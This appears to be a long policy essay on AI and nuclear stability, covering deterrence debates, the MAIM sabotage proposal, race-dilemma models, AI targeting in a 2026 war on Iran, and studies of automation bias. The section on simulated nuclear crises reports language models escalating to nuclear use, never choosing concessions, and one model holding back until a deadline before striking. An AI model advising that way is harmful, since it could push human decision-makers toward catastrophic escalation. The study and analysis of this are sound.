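The claim that a 95% capability would be of little use has a more serious weakness. Supporters of damage limitation recognise that resolve depends partly on the balance of forces, because leaders who expect smaller losses will probably run greater risks. The rival would know this. A partly effective capability could therefore decide the outcome of a crisis in which neither side's survival was at stake, even if it was far too unreliable to use in an attack.

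### What could upset the conclusion

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion. That depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods in which those states' forces are vulnerable.

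The victim might not notice some of these periods. Rivals can see a country building thousands of interceptors or filling the sea with sensors, but they may not notice that its AI has suddenly become much better at analysing intelligence the country already collects. A government that does not know about a threat has no reason to build decoys. This is a large concession, because much of the case for deterrence depends on the defender's response.

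The two authors reply that the leading state would still need time to test the new system, change its military plans and persuade its leaders to rely on it. The Pentagon took eight months to add a second supplier to its chatbot portal, which lends this some support, although a government would presumably move faster if it had a chance to disarm its main rival.

They also concede that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee, against which today's countermeasures give little assurance. They consider cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control. An intrusion that only delayed retaliation might give the attacker time to find the remaining submarines and launchers. Nuclear powers have prepared for losing contact with their leaders (each British missile submarine, for instance, carries a sealed letter from the prime minister), but these arrangements differ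 from country to country.

These concessions narrow the dispute with Aschenbrenner, who expects such a takeoff. He and the deterrence scholars disagree not only about nuclear forces but also about how quickly AI will improve and how quickly armies can use it. The slower build-up in Pimpale's scenario, by contrast, would give the defender the time and warning that Winter-Levy and Lalwani count on.

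### Accepting losses, or winning without a fight

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed the two authors, was not fully convinced that an attacker needs near certainty. She suggested that if a state could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 missiles, its leaders might see the remaining five as a very different danger from all 300. Pimpale likewise defines a successful strike as one that destroys "almost all" of the enemy's weapons and spares the attacker unacceptable damage. Missile defence would intercept any weapons that survived.

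How well missile defence works after a first strike depends on how many warheads survive. If each interception is independent, a defence that stops 90% of warheads would have about a 59% chance of stopping all of the warheads from five single-warhead missiles. Against a surviving submarine with 200 warheads, even a defence that stops 99% would have about an 87% chance of letting at least one through.

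The attack would also kill more people than the tens of thousands that Pimpale expects. Fetter and Sankaran estimate a similar toll, 10,000 to 40,000 deaths, for an attack with very small warheads on US missile silos alone, compared with 1 to 7 million with current warheads. But a comprehensive attack would also have to hit bomber bases and command posts, and they estimate that it would still kill several million people.

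A state with nuclear primacy might not need to attack. Pimpale argues that it would have enormous leverage even if it never used a nuclear weapon, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. This argument is harder to rebut than the case for accepting losses. Neither state can test whether the rival's weapons would survive, so uncertainty could frighten both governments, and the weaker one might give in first.

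The weaker state would also have alternatives to giving in, such as automating retaliation. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses this as a way to make nuclear threats more credible, though it would also increase the danger of an accidental war. The weaker state's choice would depend heavily on what the stronger state demanded. A government that expected to lose most of its nuclear forces might back down over a disputed island, but it would have little to lose by refusing a demand to give up power.

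## The argument that seeking the advantage makes war more likely

A government that sought a decisive strategic advantage could cause a war even if the advantage proved unattainable. Its rivals would have to respond before anyone knew whether their nuclear weapons were still safe, and some possible responses, such as sabotage or a higher state of alert, are themselves dangerous. People who make this argument oppose the attempt however likely they think it is to succeed.

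### The dilemma

Goldstein and Salib (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. They argue that the country that builds AGI first will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear powers will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, no matter who is ahead.

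An AI lead would still be useful if nuclear deterrence held, because nuclear threats do little to deter smaller conflicts. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars more easily, and perhaps to start more of them. If the United States lost the AI race, it might be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory.

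If AGI did threaten deterrence, governments could preserve it in several ways, all of which would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion more likely. They could let more people order a launch, so that assassinating the president would not prevent one. They could build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weak state could threaten to wreck the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent.

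In a third case, which the dilemma leaves out, nobody knows whether deterrence still works. This could last for years and may be the most dangerous case. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on much of this. In it, James Fearon doubts that AGI will ever make a disarming first strike reliable, while Karl Mueller points out that the fear of such a strike could still lead a government to attack. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees "widening perception gaps" already shaping nuclear relations between the United States and China.

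### How Russia and China have responded so far

So far, Russia and China have complained mainly about missile defence, particularly Golden Dome, the US programme ordered in January 2025. It includes space-based interceptors, which are satellites carrying small rockets meant to hit missiles soon after launch. In a joint statement of May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" because it ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons. A country has much more to fear from a rival's offensive missiles if that rival can also block retaliation. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that Russia and China also accused the United States of deliberately acquiring a "first strike" capability.

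China and Russia repeated the complaint in May 2026, only days after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Wang reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. They have treated AI differently. According to Interfax (2025), they noted in the 2025 statement that they needed to cooperate further on its military uses.

Both governments benefit from portraying the United States as the aggressor, and Russia has long had its own missile defences around Moscow. But some American critics share the concern, including Lamb and Grego (2026), who wrote *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* for War on the Rocks, a national security publication.

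The evidence that these fears affect what the two countries do is much stronger for some kinds of response than for others.

The most direct response to a rival's AI lead is a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival before it grows too strong. The obvious targets are data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might expect to keep such a war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and might prefer the risk of war to permanent insecurity. Neither Russia nor China appears to have publicly threatened American data centres for this purpose. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of profound disadvantage.

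The leading state might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. But they thought a state was more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. If so, a state that won the race could still face pressure to go to war, because its advantage would shrink as others caught up.

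Larger arsenals are easier to document. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, and does not officially cite AI or missile defence as a reason for expanding them. Much of the growth came before Golden Dome and the current wave of AI, so neither can fully explain it.

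Launch on warning helps a state whose missiles might not survive an attack, but a false alarm could then start a war. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in 2024, allows the use of nuclear weapons if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia. It lists missile defences, hypersonic weapons and attack drones among the dangers that deterrence must counter, but not AI. The Pentagon says China has been practising launch on warning since 2017, which also predates Golden Dome.

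The link to missile defence is clearest for new delivery systems. In March 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, among other weapons designed to avoid American interceptors. He described them as Russia's answer to the 2002 US withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences. This is good evidence that a rival will spend heavily to get around a defence long before that defence can stop a full-scale attack.

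Leaders may also have less time to decide, and in a launch-on-warning scenario they may already have only minutes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, warns that AI able to track submarines and mobile launchers would give both sides a reason to fire early in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal launch decisions. Russia does have Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation, but the Soviet Union built it in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders.

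On this evidence, missile defence has led Russia to develop new weapons, but AI's effect on Russian and Chinese nuclear policy is still mostly a prediction. The two effects could become hard to separate, because a rival that fears AI will make interceptors cheap has more reason to worry about Golden Dome.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same danger and try to turn it into a source of stability. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so they want governments to make that threat openly and in an orderly way. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM).

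The threat would work in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a dangerous one, it could covertly degrade the model's training, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally widen the hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people.

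MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would attack first to stop a project before it is completed. Mazarr thinks this reverses the Cold War arrangement, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation.

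**Unclear red lines.** In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper argues that AI research will be automated gradually, so a state could approach the red line through many small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Waiting for full automation would leave very little time to react.

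Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a national blackout would be much easier to notice than a company's AI systems starting to do AI research with little human help.

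**AI progress is hard for rivals to see.** A model can become much more capable after its main training, and even its developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be at a given task, so foreign spies would know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already watch rival AI projects, and that spying could support an early, rough form of deterrence until better verification exists. It is plausible that spies could monitor large data centres, but less plausible that they could detect a change in research methods inside one.

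**Sabotage may only cause delay.** Developers keep copies of their models and can restart an interrupted training run. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In exercises that MIRI's author took part in, the United States and China sabotaged each other repeatedly and both kept making progress, only more slowly. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay is still useful because it gives time to negotiate and makes the rival spend money on protection.

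Mazarr argues that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race itself. They argue that frightened states would attack even without agreed steps, and that such steps would at least make the attacks smaller and more predictable.

Whether the doctrine makes escalation more likely depends on what governments would do without it. If they would sabotage each other anyway, clear steps could prevent a panicked attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, a policy of preparing preventive attacks could add to the danger. Wildeford is also sceptical of the doctrine in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state would gain a decisive lead, because the United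 States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could quickly widen that gap.

The proposal also requires states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed, since heavy protection would look like preparation to seek dominance. Mazarr instead recommends dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that attacking it is pointless, and making formal promises not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to winning or slowing the race. Resilience would remove some of the temptation to attack, but it would also protect a state that really was trying to dominate the others.

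### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on the racers' own belief that superintelligence would defeat any military. A rival government that shared this belief would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to attack. The argument does not apply to someone who expects superintelligence to bring only gradual gains, but that person also has much less reason to race.

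Katzke and Futerman also dispute the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first two rows below, before arguing against it. The last two rows illustrate the trust dilemma with invented numbers.

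| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth less in the trust dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma because it may lead to a war, an AI that nobody controls, or a seizure of power at home. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A government should therefore hold back if *q* is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *q* is high enough, so a treaty would have to change the payoffs to make holding back the better choice.

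Much therefore depends on whether inspectors could raise *q*. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description is closer to the present situation, since the companies nearest to superintelligence train their models for ordinary customers. If a government started a separate project, it would be easier to recognise.

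### The suicide region

David Tan, an economist, first circulated a model in December 2025 that gives a more pessimistic answer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, begins with an ordinary nuclear stand-off. A government will strike first only if what it would gain from success is greater than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

Here *V*\* is the smallest gain that would make the attack worthwhile, *I* is the cost of mounting it, *p* is the chance that it prevents retaliation, and *D* is the damage if it fails. The formula comes from comparing the expected result of an attack, *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, with the result of waiting, which Tan sets at zero because waiting preserves the peace.

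Suppose, with invented figures, that the attack costs 1 unit, failure costs 100, and the chance of success is 90%. Then

*V*\* = (1 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.9 ≈ 12.2

If failure does 1,000 units of damage to the attacker, the threshold rises to about 112. Nuclear deterrence works this way, because worse retaliation raises the gain an attacker needs before attacking makes sense. Better technology can weaken this deterrent. If AI raised the chance of success to 99%, and the damage from failure were again 100, the threshold would fall to about 2.

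The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. A government that expected its rival to disarm it next year would need a smaller gain to justify attacking now.

Tan argues that a race to AGI has no such restraint. Here *p* is the chance that AGI turns out to be safe, and *D* is the damage from a global catastrophe if it is not. The catastrophe would hit both countries, whoever caused it. A country that is sure its rival will deploy AGI anyway cannot protect itself by holding back, so *D* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the winner takes everything, the country deploys when the prize exceeds *I*/*p*, which is about 1.1 with the same figures.

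Between 1.1 and 12.2, each country deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If *D* is 1,000, it extends from 1.1 to about 112. A government that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to deploy first.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. Let *r* be the chance that it holds back if the first country does. The threshold then becomes

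(*I* + *r*(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

The model reduces to Tan's race when *r* is zero and to the nuclear formula, where the brake works fully, when *r* is one. Even a 50% chance (*r* = 0.5) would raise the threshold from 1.1 to about 6.7. The model therefore shows how dangerous a race is once both sides have given up on restraint, but not that they have to give up on it.

RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a more hopeful model. Tan says mutual restraint can be stable in that model if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed what the country that finishes first stands to gain. He replies that the model describes governments choosing before a race begins, whereas in his own the rival is already accelerating.

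He proposes either making the country that deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage or having the winner share the benefits. In his formula, guaranteeing the loser half the benefits removes the reason to go first. Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to share peaceful benefits with China after winning is a weaker version, because China would have to trust the United States to keep a promise it could by then break.

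### The risk of holding back alone

The obvious reply is that a country that holds back alone may lose. It would get the worst result in either of the dilemmas above. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a rival could dominate the losing country, and even if deterrence holds, that country could have much less influence abroad. A government that is unsure of its rival's intentions can reasonably refuse to take that risk.

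Delay could also be dangerous. In the same collection as Mueller and Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. But her argument depends on both speed and openness, and a race for military advantage would probably bring only speed, because competitors have little reason to be open. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that haste leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

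Few of the critics recommend that the United States stop on its own. Mazarr wants it to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Katzke and Futerman think a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. This distinction addresses much of the objection, but rivals might not believe that the United States has only the more modest aim, because the same data centres can serve both purposes and American officials talk about winning a race.

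### What restraint is on offer

Formal nuclear arms control is weaker than it has been for decades. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited the US and Russian strategic arsenals. *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT, describes a deadlock in which Washington wants China in any new agreement and Moscow wants to count NATO's combined arsenals. In a joint statement in May 2026, Russia and China called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

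At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). The three countries plan talks on reducing these risks, the Arms Control Association reported in December (*China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). This is some progress, but agreeing to talk is still far from agreeing to limit interceptors or warheads.

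In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the main commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, but it is not binding. It also doesn't cover AI used to find submarines or sort intelligence, which could put pressure on a president even if it has no role in the launch order.

Leaders of AI companies have proposed a different kind of restraint. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to a December article in Axios, "AI leaders beg". In November Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how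 much smarter than people AI can get". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

These proposals are mainly meant to keep AI safe and under human control, and they would not limit missile defence or nuclear forces. They might still reduce the danger of war by making sudden advances less likely. But if the best open Chinese models are three to seven months behind, waiting two to three months could use up much of the American lead unless China waited too. Amodei himself opposes a general pause.

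Other proposals are meant to make restraint easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" with common standards, such as separate hardware for military AI, so that outsiders can tell it from civilian AI. MIRI proposes setting limits much earlier, on advanced chips and large data centres, which are easier to see than research methods. These limits would make cheating easier to catch, but countries would have to give up more of AI's benefits.

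### Where the four positions disagree

The cases for rapid adoption, for a decisive AI lead, for the survival of deterrence and for restraint differ partly over how much risk is acceptable. They also give different answers to several questions of fact:

- **Results so far.** Has frontier AI made the agencies that use it more effective, or only busier? The adoption argument needs real gains.
- **Retaliatory weapons.** Could AI help an attacker find and disable all of a rival's submarines, launchers and silos, or its command system? Aschenbrenner thinks so, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt it.
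- **Missile defence.** Could interceptors stop the surviving warheads for less than a rival would spend on adding more? Pimpale's case depends on this.
- **The length of a lead.** Could one country's AI get far enough ahead, for long enough, to produce and deploy the weapons before others copied or countered them?
- **Rivals' reactions.** Would other nuclear powers notice the attempt in time, and would they respond with negotiations, new weapons or an attack? The case for restraint is strongest if they would notice early and feel desperate.

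## What military and official use has shown so far

Supporters of rapid adoption expect AI to make agencies more effective. By late 2026 there was some evidence to check this against, from a war in which the US military relied heavily on AI, from experiments on language models and on people who take advice from AI, and from studies of programmers. Most of it measures speed or volume rather than results.

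### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. These figures appear in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, who describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as central to the effort. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

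Conley's example is more convincing because a pilot can act on a warning immediately and has little use for one that is half an hour old. But both commanders were describing their own operations, so neither account is independent.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to the first day's total. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials as saying that the US military has built up its list of targets in Iran over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. An opening attack on fixed sites depends heavily on that preparation, and on having enough aircraft and missiles. After the first day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day, as one would expect if the opening attack used up a stock of plans, although there could be other reasons.

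*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sensors and networks also improved over those two decades, so the reduction in staff can't all be attributed to AI.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did in Iran. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents inside Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Brennan calls it an additional reasoning layer. Under all three descriptions, Claude could have influenced which sites people looked at, but none has enough detail to estimate how many strikes would have gone differently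 without it.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, US forces appear to have hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab with Tomahawk cruise missiles. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died.

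The school lay inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Early reports blamed people for the mistake. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A preliminary military inquiry traced the mistake to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the legal analysis site Just Security.

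Later reports gave AI a larger part:

- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises these findings under a headline that goes further than they do.
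- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person took the final decision.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", September 2026). Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", June 2026).

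These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and a fast system may then have turned it into a recommendation for a reviewer who had little time to question it. The Pentagon had also made such mistakes harder to catch through a change unrelated to AI. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had drastically cut back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental targeting of civilians.

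AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school, and software can do both for every target on a list. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them.

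The Pentagon had not published its inquiry's findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the government can yet say how much AI contributed. Investigators gave the findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, and on 19 May Cooper said the work was "coming to an end". An official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more examination. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November.

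### Fast targeting and the outcome of the war

Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", which would leave little use for faster planning.

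Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That criticism of the leaders is fair, but the result is not strong evidence against AI. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and did not win decisively there either.

Nobody can rerun the war without AI to see whether it would have gone worse, but the military could get part of the answer from exercises. It could give several planning teams the same intelligence, choose at random which ones use Maven, and hide schools and decoys among the targets. It could then compare the teams' mistakes as well as their speed. In a real war, it could investigate a random sample of strikes and check whether errors were more common where reviewers had relied on AI. Lewis considers such checks more important than whether a human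 or a machine makes the decision.

Fair comparisons of work with and without AI may be getting harder to arrange. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found that its new trial of programmers gave unreliable results, mainly because more of them declined to join a study that would make them work without AI. Officers can order soldiers to work without AI, but soldiers who have only ever planned strikes with Maven would probably do badly without it, which would make the software seem more useful than it is.

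Earlier Pentagon measurements, reported by Air Force Times, found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures first appeared in 2024 and are a poor guide to the system's performance now, but they show that a system can save a great deal of time while making more mistakes than the people it helps.

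### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Simulations can test situations that no government would create on purpose. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three frontier models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only that model.

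| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident on a turn when it had already chosen an extreme action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

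GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often, and won more often, when games had a deadline. Without a deadline it used them 17% of the time and never won, while with one it used them in every game and won 75% of games. In one crisis it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before time ran out.

Payne's work follows simpler studies. He reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

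None of this predicts what a government would do with a model's advice. Payne's sample is small, companies have since released newer models, and no people played the same games for comparison. Every game had to end with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. He also can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it.

The change in GPT-5.2 is still a useful warning for anyone considering such a model as an adviser. Staff who had tested it only in exercises without time pressure would have thought it cautious, and could have received very different advice in a real crisis.

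### When people defer to AI

A model's mistakes matter less if the person using it notices them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

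People in the middle of the range for knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. But the pattern is a concern for a department that is giving chatbots to three million people, because a short introduction to AI could move many of them from the bottom of the range to the middle.

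Better training might help. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

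Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested rather than untested, whereas the description made little difference to the young civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. Their totals are close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include many in which the participant had already given the same answer as the AI and so had no need to switch.

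Rejecting good advice from a computer can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the computer system of the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down, killing 290 people. Training therefore has to teach people when to trust AI, because distrusting it in general is also dangerous.

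Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on over-reliance on automation in a military population, which shows how little is known about it. The cadets were looking at pictures of aircraft, so the results may not apply to officers reading a language model's summary of an intelligence file. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

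More accurate models will not necessarily solve the problem, because an officer who has seen many correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people followed bad advice more often when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Software and office work

The best measurements of AI's effect on output come from commercial programming. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at large companies. Those with access to an early AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

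For Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the researchers followed more than 100,000 developers through successive generations of tools, up to agents that work unattended. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The increase shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing a product:

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
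|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four large app stores, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps.

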